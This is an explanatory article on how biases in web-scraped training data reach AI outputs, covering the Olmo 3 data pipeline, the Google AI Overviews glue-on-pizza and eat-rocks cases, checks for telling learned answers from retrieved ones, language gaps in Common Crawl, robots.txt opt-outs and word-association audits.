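# Biases in training data scraped from the web, and how they surface in AI outputs

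## How web pages become a model's answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, most of it from the public web. The web contains encyclopaedia entries and sound medical advice, but also slurs, old assumptions about who does which job, hoaxes, and jokes that only a forum's regulars would recognise. Some people wrote a great deal of it and others almost none. The resulting skews are the biases in web-scraped training data, and they can appear in a chatbot's answer to someone who never saw the original page.

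To explain such an answer, one needs to know how web pages contribute to it. In an invented example, a forum thread from 2013 is titled "How do I get limescale out of a kettle?" Four people recommend vinegar or citric acid, and a fifth recommends throwing the kettle into the sea.

### From crawl to corpus

The process begins with a web crawl, a collection of pages that a program copies automatically from the public web. The largest open one is Common Crawl, run by a nonprofit of the same name. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), two weeks of crawling in August 2026 collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, an account of a 2025 investigation by The Atlantic, reports that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon are among the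 companies that have used the archive for training.

A crawl stores each page as raw code, but a model needs plain text, so the next step is to extract the text. In the August archive, the raw files take up 84.78 tebibytes in compressed form and the extracted text only 5.84. Most of what disappears is code, menus and advertising, but useful context can be lost too. *CORTEX* (2026) notes that Resiliparse, a common extraction tool, does not reliably recover a page's publication date. Extraction keeps the words of the kettle thread but may remove whatever else showed visitors that the last reply was a joke.

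Few developers fully document what happens next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, including the number of documents at each step.

| Step | What the step removes | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 104 crawls, up to the end of 2024 | | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Spam and adult sites; pages that are too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English | 38.8 billion |
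| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-deduplication | Copies that differ only in details such as headers | 9.8 billion |
| Passage deduplication | Long passages that recur across or within pages | 9.7 billion |
| Sampling for the final mix | Mostly pages with low quality scores or on less favoured topics | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty makes it into the final mix, though many of the discarded documents are copies of one that stays. *CuraWeb* (2026) also found many copies when it removed exact duplicates from twelve years of Common Crawl, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Deduplication changes how much weight a joke carries, because it reduces a thousand word-for-word copies of the kettle reply to one but keeps every retelling in different words.

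The sampling step depends on a quality classifier, a program that scores text by its resemblance to a chosen set of good documents. For Olmo 3, that set included chatbot conversations and ELI5, a collection of questions and plain-language answers from Reddit. A forum thread with a clear question and brisk replies could therefore score well even if it includes a joke. High-scoring pages are also repeated in the training data. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40 per cent of pages on a topic are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times.

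The last step is to mix the web pages with other sources. Web pages supply 76.1 per cent of the Olmo 3 mix, academic PDFs 13.6 per cent and computer code 6.9 per cent; Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04 per cent. To set the balance of topics, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and worked out which mixture would score best on tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and question answering. That mixture leaned heavily towards science and software. These steps produce a pretraining corpus, the body of text on which a model first learns to predict. Olmo 3's corpus contains 5.9 trillion tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one.

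### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole corpus.

Consider the opening "I asked the nurse a question, and". Suppose that it occurs 100 times in the corpus, and that "she" follows 80 times and "he" 20 times. For each occurrence the model incurs a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that it gave to the word that came next. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two pronouns incurs an average penalty of 0.69. One that gives "she" a probability of 0.8 incurs 0.50, the lowest average possible, and one that goes up to 0.9 incurs 0.54. Training therefore pulls the model towards the skew in the text and no further.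 (A real model generalises from millions of related sentences instead of counting one, but the pull is the same.)

The result is a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to behave as an assistant. Its output can be more skewed than its training data, which is called amplification. For example, if the corpus uses "she" in 80 of 100 cases, a program that always picks the most likely word will write "she" in all 100.

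The penalty does not depend on whether a statement is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that statements in the corpus carry no "true/false" labels and that the model trains only on positive examples of fluent language. The statements also carry no labels for fairness or seriousness, so "use vinegar" and "throw it into the sea" are both text for the model to match.

The model may still pick up indirect cues. If people tend to reply to jokes with laughter, recognising a joke helps to predict the reply, provided the laughter was kept when the page's text was extracted. Repetition also helps. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) observes that large models seldom get often-mentioned facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday. Some developers also check for accuracy before training starts. The pipeline for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026),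 a model trained partly on Common Crawl pages up to October 2025, scores every document on qualities including factual accuracy and safety. But such a filter only determines which pages are included, and the prediction penalty treats the true and false sentences on those pages alike.

Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model that matches its corpus well will make errors even if every statement in the corpus is correct. Their example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, the base model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A false answer alone is therefore weak evidence that a false page caused it.

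### Post-training and the two routes to an answer

A base model continues text, so it might well follow the kettle question with a second question from another forum user. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards. This is the first stage at which developers can mark an answer as false or unfair. Kalai and colleagues report that post-training reduces certain errors that base models copy from their training data, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

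It does not necessarily erase what the model learned before. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) includes a small demonstration on Claude 3 Sonnet, an older assistant from Anthropic. When the researchers gave it the nurse sentence to complete, it offered five endings, three with "she" and two with "he". When they raised an internal feature associated with awareness of gender bias to five times its normal maximum, the model answered that the sentence typically takes a feminine pronoun and added that this was a stereotype. The model had still contained information about the usual pronoun when it gave the earlier, fairly balanced answers.

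A model can answer a question in either of two ways. The answer may be *learned*, meaning the model produces it from internal numbers set during training. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none searched the web, and all three gave a wrong title.

The information in an answer may also be looked up. In retrieval, the system finds documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. Post-training can prepare a model for this too. For example, one version of Olmo 3 was trained to call outside tools when a user wants information.

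The kettle thread could reach a model through either training or retrieval. In training it is one page among billions, and thousands of other pages support its four sensible replies, but in retrieval it may be one of a handful of documents, or the only one. Filtering the training corpus doesn't prevent this, because a search system keeps its own index, which can still include in full a page that the developers removed before training.

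### Three faults

People tend to use the word "bias" for quite different problems with web text. One is underrepresentation, where a group, language or dialect has a smaller share of the text than of the relevant population. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites surveys in which women and girls made up only 8.8 to 15 per cent of Wikipedia's contributors. It also notes that OpenAI gathered the training pages for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links from Reddit, and that in 2016 men made up 67 per cent of Reddit's users in the United States. The problem is missing text, so there is no offending page to delete.

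A stereotyped association is a statistical link between a social group and a trait that a model has learned from text. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, another older Anthropic model, for a love story about a nurse. By default, the model wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the story had already begun with the nurse "and his partner", it sometimes changed the plot to make the nurse a woman. The problem here is the pattern in the text about nurses, which is plentiful.

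Models can also repeat jokes as serious answers. In 2024, Google's search assistant presented a joke about putting glue on pizza as cooking advice, reproducing the words without the intention behind them. The answer didn't insult anyone or leave any group out, so filtering out hateful language or adding more text from neglected groups would not have prevented it.

Bender and colleagues were mainly concerned with gaps and stereotypes. Their paper introduced the term "stochastic parrot" for a model that strings words together without access to their meaning. They argued that each stage, from who feels welcome on a website to which pages a filter keeps, favours people who are already dominant. They also warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when nobody documents a corpus at the start and it then grows too large to document later. They advised teams to collect only as much text as they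 could document, but developers went on to build much larger training sets. The largest in the paper's survey of models held 745 gigabytes, while the web text for Olmo 3 comes to 36.5 terabytes even after deduplication.

The paper's claims about meaning have held up less well than its claims about data. *Stop saying LLM* (2025) objects that the parrot thesis predicts nothing about the abilities models have shown since 2022. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports evidence, from five models and tasks that resemble invented languages, that models do use meaning to abstract. The concern about data doesn't depend on that dispute, because a model that understands what a nurse is will still lower its training penalty by matching the pronouns its corpus uses for nurses.

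### Two senses of "bias"

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, blame much of the confusion in debates about algorithms on the fact that some people use "bias" as a neutral description and others as an accusation. They start from the neutral meaning, a deviation from a standard. The standard can be statistical, in which case the bias is a skew away from some reference figure, or moral, in which case it is unfair treatment. Something can be biased by one standard and not the other, although Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that morally important bias can result from the statistical kind. For example, a single story about a female nurse wrongs no one, but a program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs could deny a man an interview if it also associates nursing with women.

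Even in the statistical sense, any measurement of bias in a corpus or a model's answers depends on the chosen reference. The earlier model, which gives "she" a probability of 0.8, is unbiased relative to its corpus, where the share was also 80 per cent. If 90 per cent of nurses in some country are women, the same model is biased towards men by ten points relative to that workforce, but towards women by thirty points relative to an even split. Published figures do not always make clear which reference was used.

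The choice of reference can determine whether a change counts as a bias or an improvement. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, trained nine small models, gave them the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people, and compared the tone of the completions with that of the original sentences. In the originals, 12.6 per cent of the sentences about Hispanic and Latino Americans were negative, the highest share for any ethnic group in the comparison. Most of the models wrote less negatively about this group. That deviation is a bias if the reference is Wikipedia, but an improvement if the reference is equal treatment.

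## Was the bad answer learned or looked up?

In May 2024 Google brought AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These summaries, written by a language model, appear with the ordinary search results. Within a couple of weeks, screenshots of strange answers were all over social media. The best known was a response to the search "cheese not sticking to pizza". According to Landymore, in *The Reason That Google’s AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza*, the overview first suggested mixing cheese into the sauce, then recommended adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce" for more "tackiness".

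People soon found the likely source, an eleven-year-old Reddit comment in a thread titled "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily". The comment had eight upvotes and was almost certainly a joke. Google's system repeated its silly answer even though the top reply in the same thread gave a sensible one, that the pizza had too much sauce.

### Why training was the wrong suspect

Many reports blamed the training data. Google had recently agreed to pay Reddit for its users' posts, and 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* argued that random posts were poisoning Google's AI. Landymore blamed the practice of feeding models as much scraped text as possible.

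Google gave a different explanation at the end of the month. According to its *AI Overviews*, the feature's model works with Google's search ranking systems rather than simply generating text from training data, and the company built the feature to show only information that top web results support. Google attributed the mistakes to misread questions, misread nuances of language and a shortage of good pages on some subjects. It blamed the glue advice on "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums".

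Google had an interest in defending its model, but other evidence supports its account. MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong* also judged it highly likely that the feature used retrieval. The best evidence came in June, when a developer, Colin McMillen, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza". 9to5Google reported that the overview again recommended glue, this time based on news articles about the original mistake. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) noted that The Verge got the same result, in an answer that cited a Business Insider article. Those articles were only weeks old, so training could explain the answer only if Google had retrained the model on them almost immediately, whereas a search index adds new articles all the time.

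The common account is therefore wrong about how the comment reached the answer. The comment had been public for eleven years, so it may well have been in the model's training data too, but deleting it from that data would have left the thread in the search index.

### Rocks and data voids

Another overview answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" by saying that UC Berkeley geologists recommended "eating at least one small rock per day" because rocks contain minerals and vitamins important for digestive health (Gruber, 2024). The advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, but the overview linked to the website of ResFrac, a geology software company. ResFrac had reposted part of the article in 2021 because the geophysicist pictured in it was one of the company's advisers.

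ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) contains the same eight-word phrase about eating a rock, along with the Berkeley geologists and the vitamins. The reposted paragraph doesn't mention The Onion, although the page links to the full article. A reader who knew The Onion would have seen the joke at once on its own site, but there were fewer signs of satire on the website of a company that employs geologists.

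Google called this case a data void. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018, and *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant material is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. A search engine ranks whatever it has, so when nobody has written a serious page, a poor one can rank first. Google said that practically no one had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, and hardly anyone had written about it seriously.

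Golebiewski and boyd were mostly worried about people who fill voids on purpose. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, activists used Twitter and Reddit to link the town's name to "Antifa" before there were reliable reports. Newsweek then ran a headline about the claim, which made the link more visible. They also describe voids that passively reflect prejudice, such as image searches for "CEO" that return mostly white men. ResFrac's page was a joke its staff had shared, not an attack or an expression of prejudice, and years later it happened to be one of the only pages on the subject.

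Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing such a page does not solve the problem for long, because another bad page can take its place. They recommend making sure that good material exists. In one of their examples, news coverage helped by adding other voices to a search phrase that almost only white supremacists had used before. The second glue answer shows a limit to this remedy. The new pages about glue on pizza were accurate, but they quoted the bad advice, and the system repeated it. The original pizza question was also not much of a void, since the thread had a good answer at the top.

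### What the model contributed

A person who read the pizza thread would probably have ignored the joke about glue. Retrieval supplied that joke, but the model presented it as a tip, without a warning. Its failure to treat the joke as a joke depends on what it learned, because recognising one is a learned skill.

Experiments on other models suggest why an AI answer can repeat a joke. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers showed a model one real web passage for "yes" and one for "no" and recorded which one its answer agreed with. The answer agreed with a passage more often when they made that passage look more relevant, even just by adding a line saying that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references made little difference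 or made agreement less likely. The pizza thread's title was very close to the search query, which may have helped in the same way. The models in that study are now old, and the researchers had told them to use only the text provided, not what they already knew.

Later models take some account of where a claim comes from. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting descriptions of the same fictional person, place or thing. They measured how the probability of an answer changed when they added the sources. For example, if a model gave a birth date a probability of 0.5 without sources, and 0.7 when that date came from a government registry and the conflicting date from a social media user, its preference for the registry would be 0.2. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts.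 Repeating the claim from the less preferred source could reverse the preference.

A preference for institutional sources might have helped with the original pizza question, provided the model's input identified the source of the advice as an anonymous Reddit user. It would have been less useful for the other two answers, because a geology company had published the rock advice and the glue advice had appeared in the press several times by June.

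### Six checks in order

Anyone investigating a bad answer should first confirm that it is real. AI Overviews does make mistakes, and an analysis described in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) found its answers accurate about 90 per cent of the time. But in 2024 Google reported "a very large number" of faked screenshots, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, and said that those overviews had never appeared. It did not dispute the glue or rocks answers. The investigator should record the exact question, date, product and any links, then ask the question again several times.

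One failed attempt to reproduce an answer proves little, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to several instances of four chatbots. Whether the answers supported a false claim differed between instances in 3 to 4 per cent of cases for three of the chatbots, and in 17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The company may also have fixed the problem in the meantime. Fortune's reporters got no overview when they tried searches about pizza and glue in June 2024.

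The next check is to compare the answer with the pages it cites, one sentence at a time. Odd details that appear in both, such as an exact quantity or an unusual phrase, are the best evidence that the answer was looked up. The rocks answer shows why each sentence needs its own check. Its warning that pebbles can get stuck in the large intestine is not in the ResFrac text, so it must have come from another page or from the model.

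A link alone does not show where an answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note that a model may have already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a page that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalisation, and it accounted for up to 57 per cent of citations in their experiments. They define a citation as faithful only if the page supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Someone who runs the system can test this by changing the retrieved page. If changing "1/8 cup" to "1/3 cup" on the page also changes the answer, the model was using the page.

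The third check is to repeat the question with search turned off. If the bad answer disappears, it probably came from a retrieved page, and if it keeps coming back, the model has probably learned it. The investigator has to be sure that search is off. According to Alyukov and colleagues' methodological appendix, the chatbots in their study determined whether to search the web, so the same question could trigger a search one time and not the next. Outsiders cannot run this test cleanly on AI Overviews, because retrieval is part of how the feature works. Google's ordinary chatbot is only a rough substitute, since the company customised the model in AI Overviews for search.

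Varying the wording of a question gives further evidence of whether the answer was learned or looked up. A retrieved joke tends to depend on particular search terms, because other terms bring up other pages, while a prejudice absorbed from many pages should persist when the wording changes. Alyukov and colleagues used this kind of contrast to examine a report that chatbots were repeating claims from Pravda, a network of websites linked to the Kremlin. The explanation could be "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web so that models learn their claims, or data voids, which are topics on which a search finds few reliable sources.

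The researchers asked some questions about widely debunked claims and others about obscure details that appeared in Pravda's stories. Of 416 responses, 34 cited Pravda sites, almost all of them in reply to the obscure questions, and most of those did not support the false claim. The researchers concluded that data voids were the likelier cause. The study was small, and its two explanations can overlap, since propagandists can fill a void deliberately. The result is still useful for diagnosis because it shows that the bad sources appeared where good ones were scarce.

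### Searching the training text

If the developer has published the training corpus, an investigator can also search it. The best-known tool for this is OLMoTrace, which covers the full training data of several of the Allen Institute's open models. The largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

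The search is fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For each point in the answer, the program finds where the rest of the answer would fit in that list, as you would look up a word in a dictionary. The longest match from that point must be with one of the two neighbouring entries. This gives a set of phrases from the answer that appear word for word in the training data.

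Most of those phrases are common, so the tool estimates how distinctive each one is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. Long phrases with rare words get the lowest scores. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring phrases, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer as a whole. A user can open a document to see the surrounding text, which may reveal a joke.

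Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. The model may have learned the same thing from many other pages, or produced a common phrase without having learned it from any particular one. Nor does the absence of a match prove that the answer wasn't learned from the training data, because the tool finds only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. It did well on very short snippets, but on those longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first. The tool could also miss the source of a forum joke if the model paraphrased it.

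No such tool exists for closed models. An investigator can look for the page in Common Crawl, but finding it there shows only that the developer could have used it, because developers usually discard most of a crawl before training.

The last check is for system instructions, the text a company adds before the user's question. These can create a skew that is in neither the corpus nor the retrieved pages, for example by asking for more diversity than the question allows. Whoever runs the system can read the instructions and try removing them. An outsider can sometimes compare the public chatbot with the same model on the developer's API, where the chatbot's instructions may not apply. If the skew remains, post-training may still be responsible. If the developer has released the base model, the clearest test of that is to give it the same text to continue.

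### Reading the results

The checks help separate four possible causes. A memorised passage is training text that the model can reproduce nearly word for word. A diffuse association has no single source, because the model learned it from many pages.

| Likely cause | Cited pages | Search off | Question reworded | Open corpus or base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieved document | Odd details match one page | Answer usually disappears | Answer changes when other pages come up | A match in the corpus is possible but settles little |
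| One memorised passage | No page needed | Same wording returns | Wording often breaks down as the question moves away from the passage | Long, distinctive match in the corpus |
| Diffuse learned association | No page accounts for the pattern | Pattern remains | Pattern remains on average, though single answers vary | Many small examples in the corpus; base model shows the pattern |
| Post-training choice | No page accounts for the pattern | Pattern remains | Similar phrasing or the same kind of correction recurs | Base model does not show the pattern, or shows it less |

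The effects of system instructions can look like those of post-training, but they disappear when someone removes the instructions. Causes can also combine, as when a model retrieves a prejudiced page and is more likely to treat it as reliable because of what it learned in training.

The glue answer fits the first row. Google confirmed that it was real, and its wording closely resembled one Reddit comment. Nobody outside Google could test the model with search turned off, but the June answer was a partial substitute for that test because it drew on articles published after the feature launched. Google's training corpus is closed, but finding the comment there would not have changed the diagnosis. The answer can also be explained without a special instruction. If the same model had repeatedly recommended an eighth of a cup of glue without access to the web, memorisation would have been a serious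 possibility. As it was, the first things to change were which pages the system retrieved and how the model handled them, and Google later limited satire and forum posts in its overviews.

A résumé generator that makes women younger than men calls for a different approach, because any single résumé, such as one for a 34-year-old woman, is reasonable on its own. The problem appears only when someone generates many résumés for the same jobs with different names and compares them. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) did this with ChatGPT in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* and found that the women were, on average, 1.6 years younger than the men.

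That comparison serves the same purpose as checking a screenshot. The investigator would then check that the tool was not retrieving sample résumés, since a few templates could produce the same gap. If the gap persisted with search off, it would have to come from the model or its instructions. In the study, rewording the prompt did not remove the gap. When the researchers gave no name and let ChatGPT choose the applicant's gender, the men were still 1.3 years older than the women.

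OLMoTrace would help little here even if OpenAI published its corpus, because there is no telltale phrase to look up. The remaining explanations are a diffuse association in the training data and something that post-training or an instruction added. The association is the better guess, because Guilbeault and colleagues found a similar link between women and youth in GPT-2, which had no post-training as an assistant. Testing that guess requires counting descriptions of women and men across a whole corpus.

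## Auditing a web corpus for gaps and prejudice

An audit of a corpus covers who wrote the text and what they wrote about other people. It checks who wrote the text first, since a corpus may contain few insults about a group only because it rarely mentions that group.

### Who is in the crawl

Few web pages state their author's sex, age or home town, so auditors mostly count languages and web addresses. Common Crawl detects each page's main language with a program called CLD2. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6 per cent of pages in the July 2026 crawl. Only about 18 per cent of the world's people speak English, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026).

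Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, list each language's share of pages in the March 2026 crawl beside its number of speakers, including second-language speakers. The last column below gives the ratio of page share to speakers, scaled so that English equals 1.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 | 1 |
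| German | 135 | 5.98 | 1.6 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 1.7 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 0.30 |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04 | 1.9 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.02 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 3.8 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

English is not the most overrepresented language in the table relative to its number of speakers. Icelandic has 370,000 speakers and about three-quarters as many pages as Tamil, which has 85 million. Some of that gap may be measurement error, since Burkert and colleagues think CLD2 undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. Speakers of a missing language may also be represented in the crawl through another language. The Philippine web is largely in English, so many Tagalog speakers are probably in the crawl under that label. Labels can also hide gaps, as "English" hides the underrepresentation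 of African American Language.

The number of speakers is also only one possible benchmark. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) instead uses estimates of each language's share of internet users, which put English at 25.9 per cent, Chinese at 19.4 and Arabic at 5.2. English's share of the July crawl is about 15 percentage points too high by this measure, and about 23 points too high by share of speakers. Arabic is underrepresented by both measures, with roughly an eighth of the pages that its share of internet users would suggest.

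All these crawl figures count pages. W3Techs (2026) counts websites, and in June 2026 it found English on 49.7 per cent of those whose language it knew. Its survey gives a one-page site the same weight as a site with a million pages. Multilingual sites complicate both kinds of count. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15 per cent of sites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each. A survey can easily miss the language versions that its crawler doesn't reach first.

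None of these is a count of tokens, which are what a model trains on. A language with 1 per cent of the pages supplies about 2 per cent of the tokens if its pages are twice as long as the rest. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also split the same content into more tokens in some languages than in others, so a higher token count does not always mean more writing.

An audit of the crawl cannot replace an audit of the corpus, because the mix of languages changes again between the two. Wilson and colleagues examined datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, and found that English-only sets made up 57 per cent of the text by volume. Multilingual sets that included English added another 30 per cent. The ranking of languages can also change. German has more pages than Chinese in the March crawl, but *Apertus* (2025) reports that Chinese makes up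 12.7 per cent of the documents in FineWeb-2, a large non-English corpus built from Common Crawl, and German 9.4 per cent. Filtering could explain the difference, as could FineWeb-2's use of earlier crawls.

When a language has little text, a few publishers can supply much of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured the share of FineWeb-2 pages that came from state media. It was 17.8 per cent for Uyghur, 8.3 for Turkmen, 7.8 for Belarusian and 5.3 for Arabic. Russian and Chinese state outlets also publish a great deal, but their shares were only 1.0 and 0.2 per cent because those languages have so many other pages. A developer who repeats the available Uyghur pages to make up for their scarcity would also repeat the state's account of events.

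Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. Common Crawl assigns country endings, such as .de for Germany, to continents. In its 2026 figures, which run to March, European endings account for 29.7 per cent of pages, Asian ones for 8.9, South American for 3.0 and African for 0.6. North America has only 1.6 per cent because most American sites use .com, .org or .edu. The 45 per cent of pages on .com and .net could come from anywhere. Among pages assigned to a continent, Africa's share is 1.3 per cent, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live there. The true figure may be higher, since African writers use .com too. Coverage has broadened since 2009, when .com and .net made up 80 per cent of the crawl and African endings 0.03 per cent.

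Models tend to perform worse in languages with fewer pages in the corpus. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, so each tenfold increase in share went with a roughly equal rise in score. The correlation does not prove that more pages would raise a score, because languages with many pages also get more attention from developers. Newer models have narrowed the gap in scores. To collect more pages in languages other than English, Common Crawl has invited speakers of those languages since December 2024 to submit web addresses for it to crawl.

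### How opt-outs change the mix

Website owners also affect what a web corpus contains. They can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers they want to keep out and the pages those crawlers should avoid. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, follows it.

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites with those of 710 sites that often publish false or misleading claims. They selected the sites using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news sources. They fetched each site's file from servers in seven places around the world and searched it for the names of 63 AI crawlers. To see how the files had changed since September 2023, they also used copies from the Internet Archive.

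Among sites with a valid file, 60.0 per cent of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 per cent in September 2023. By May 2025, 48.3 per cent of reputable sites and 3.1 per cent of misinformation sites barred CCBot in particular.

Suppose a crawl covers 1,000 reputable sites and 200 misinformation sites, all the same size. If sites opt out at those last two rates, about 517 reputable and 194 misinformation sites remain. The misinformation share rises from 17 to 27 per cent without any new false pages.

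Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any real training sets, so whether anything like this has happened in them can only be inferred. There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. An opt-out in 2025 does not by itself remove pages that a crawler copied in 2015, and developers train on many years of crawls. Some publishers sell their articles directly to AI companies, and quality classifiers may discard part of the misinformation. Robots.txt files also do not fully show which crawlers a site blocks. When the researchers requested homepages under the name of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused, regardless of their robots.txt rules.

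The opt-outs may have a more immediate effect on answers that a chatbot looks up. In May 2025, 45 per cent of the reputable sites blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. If the good pages on an obscure subject are on sites that block it, the chatbot faces a data void even though those pages exist.

### Measuring associations between words

Once auditors know roughly who wrote a corpus, they can measure what it associates with different groups. The simplest method is to count co-occurrence, how often two words appear together. Raw counts mislead because common words appear near everything, so auditors often use pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares the count with what chance would give:

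PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of sentences that contain the word *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both words. If the two words occurred independently, *p*(*x*, *y*) would equal *p*(*x*) times *p*(*y*), and the PMI would be 0. A PMI of 1 means that they appear together twice as often as they would by chance, and −1 means half as often.

In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 sentences, "nurse" appears in 2,000, "she" in 100,000 and "he" in 150,000. "Nurse" and "she" would be expected to appear together by chance in 0.002 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 200 sentences.

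| Pair | Sentences expected by chance | Sentences found | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" and "she" | 200 | 600 | 3 | 1.58 |
| "nurse" and "he" | 300 | 150 | 0.5 | −1 |

In the sentences about nurses, "she" is four times as common as "he". "He" is the more common word in the corpus overall, and adjusting for this raises the ratio to six. The unadjusted ratio is closer to what a model learns to predict after the word "nurse", while the adjusted ratio is better for comparing nurses with other occupations.

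PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a misspelling occurs only once in the corpus, in a sentence with "nurse", its PMI with "nurse" is almost 9, far above the value for "she". Auditors ignore words below some minimum count for this reason. PMI also doesn't account for grammar. "She thanked the nurse" adds to the link between "nurse" and "she" even if the nurse was a man.

Two words can also be linked without ever sharing a sentence. If "nurse" and "midwife" both appear near "ward", "shift" and "patient", a model will treat them as similar. Word vectors capture this kind of link. A program assigns each word a list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. In a 2017 paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the standard test for prejudice in word vectors. The test takes each word's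 average similarity to one set of words, such as pleasant ones, and subtracts its average similarity to another set, such as unpleasant ones. Using vectors that other researchers had trained on Common Crawl, they found that flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, and names typical of white Americans as more pleasant than names typical of Black Americans.

### Scoring how people write about a group

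Finding two words close together does not reveal the writer's attitude. "White" appears near "racist" both in the sentence "Not every white person is racist" and in a report of a racist attack by white men. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such cases in sentences from more than 3 million English documents in Common Crawl.

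They began with 97 keywords for groups, covering categories such as nationality, religion and disability. Many of these words have other meanings, so they trained a small model to discard sentences containing phrases such as "blind date" and "Asian cuisine". A second small model then labelled each remaining sentence as positive, neutral or negative towards the group. This label, called regard, differs from overall tone because a sentence can be sad or angry without disparaging the group it mentions.

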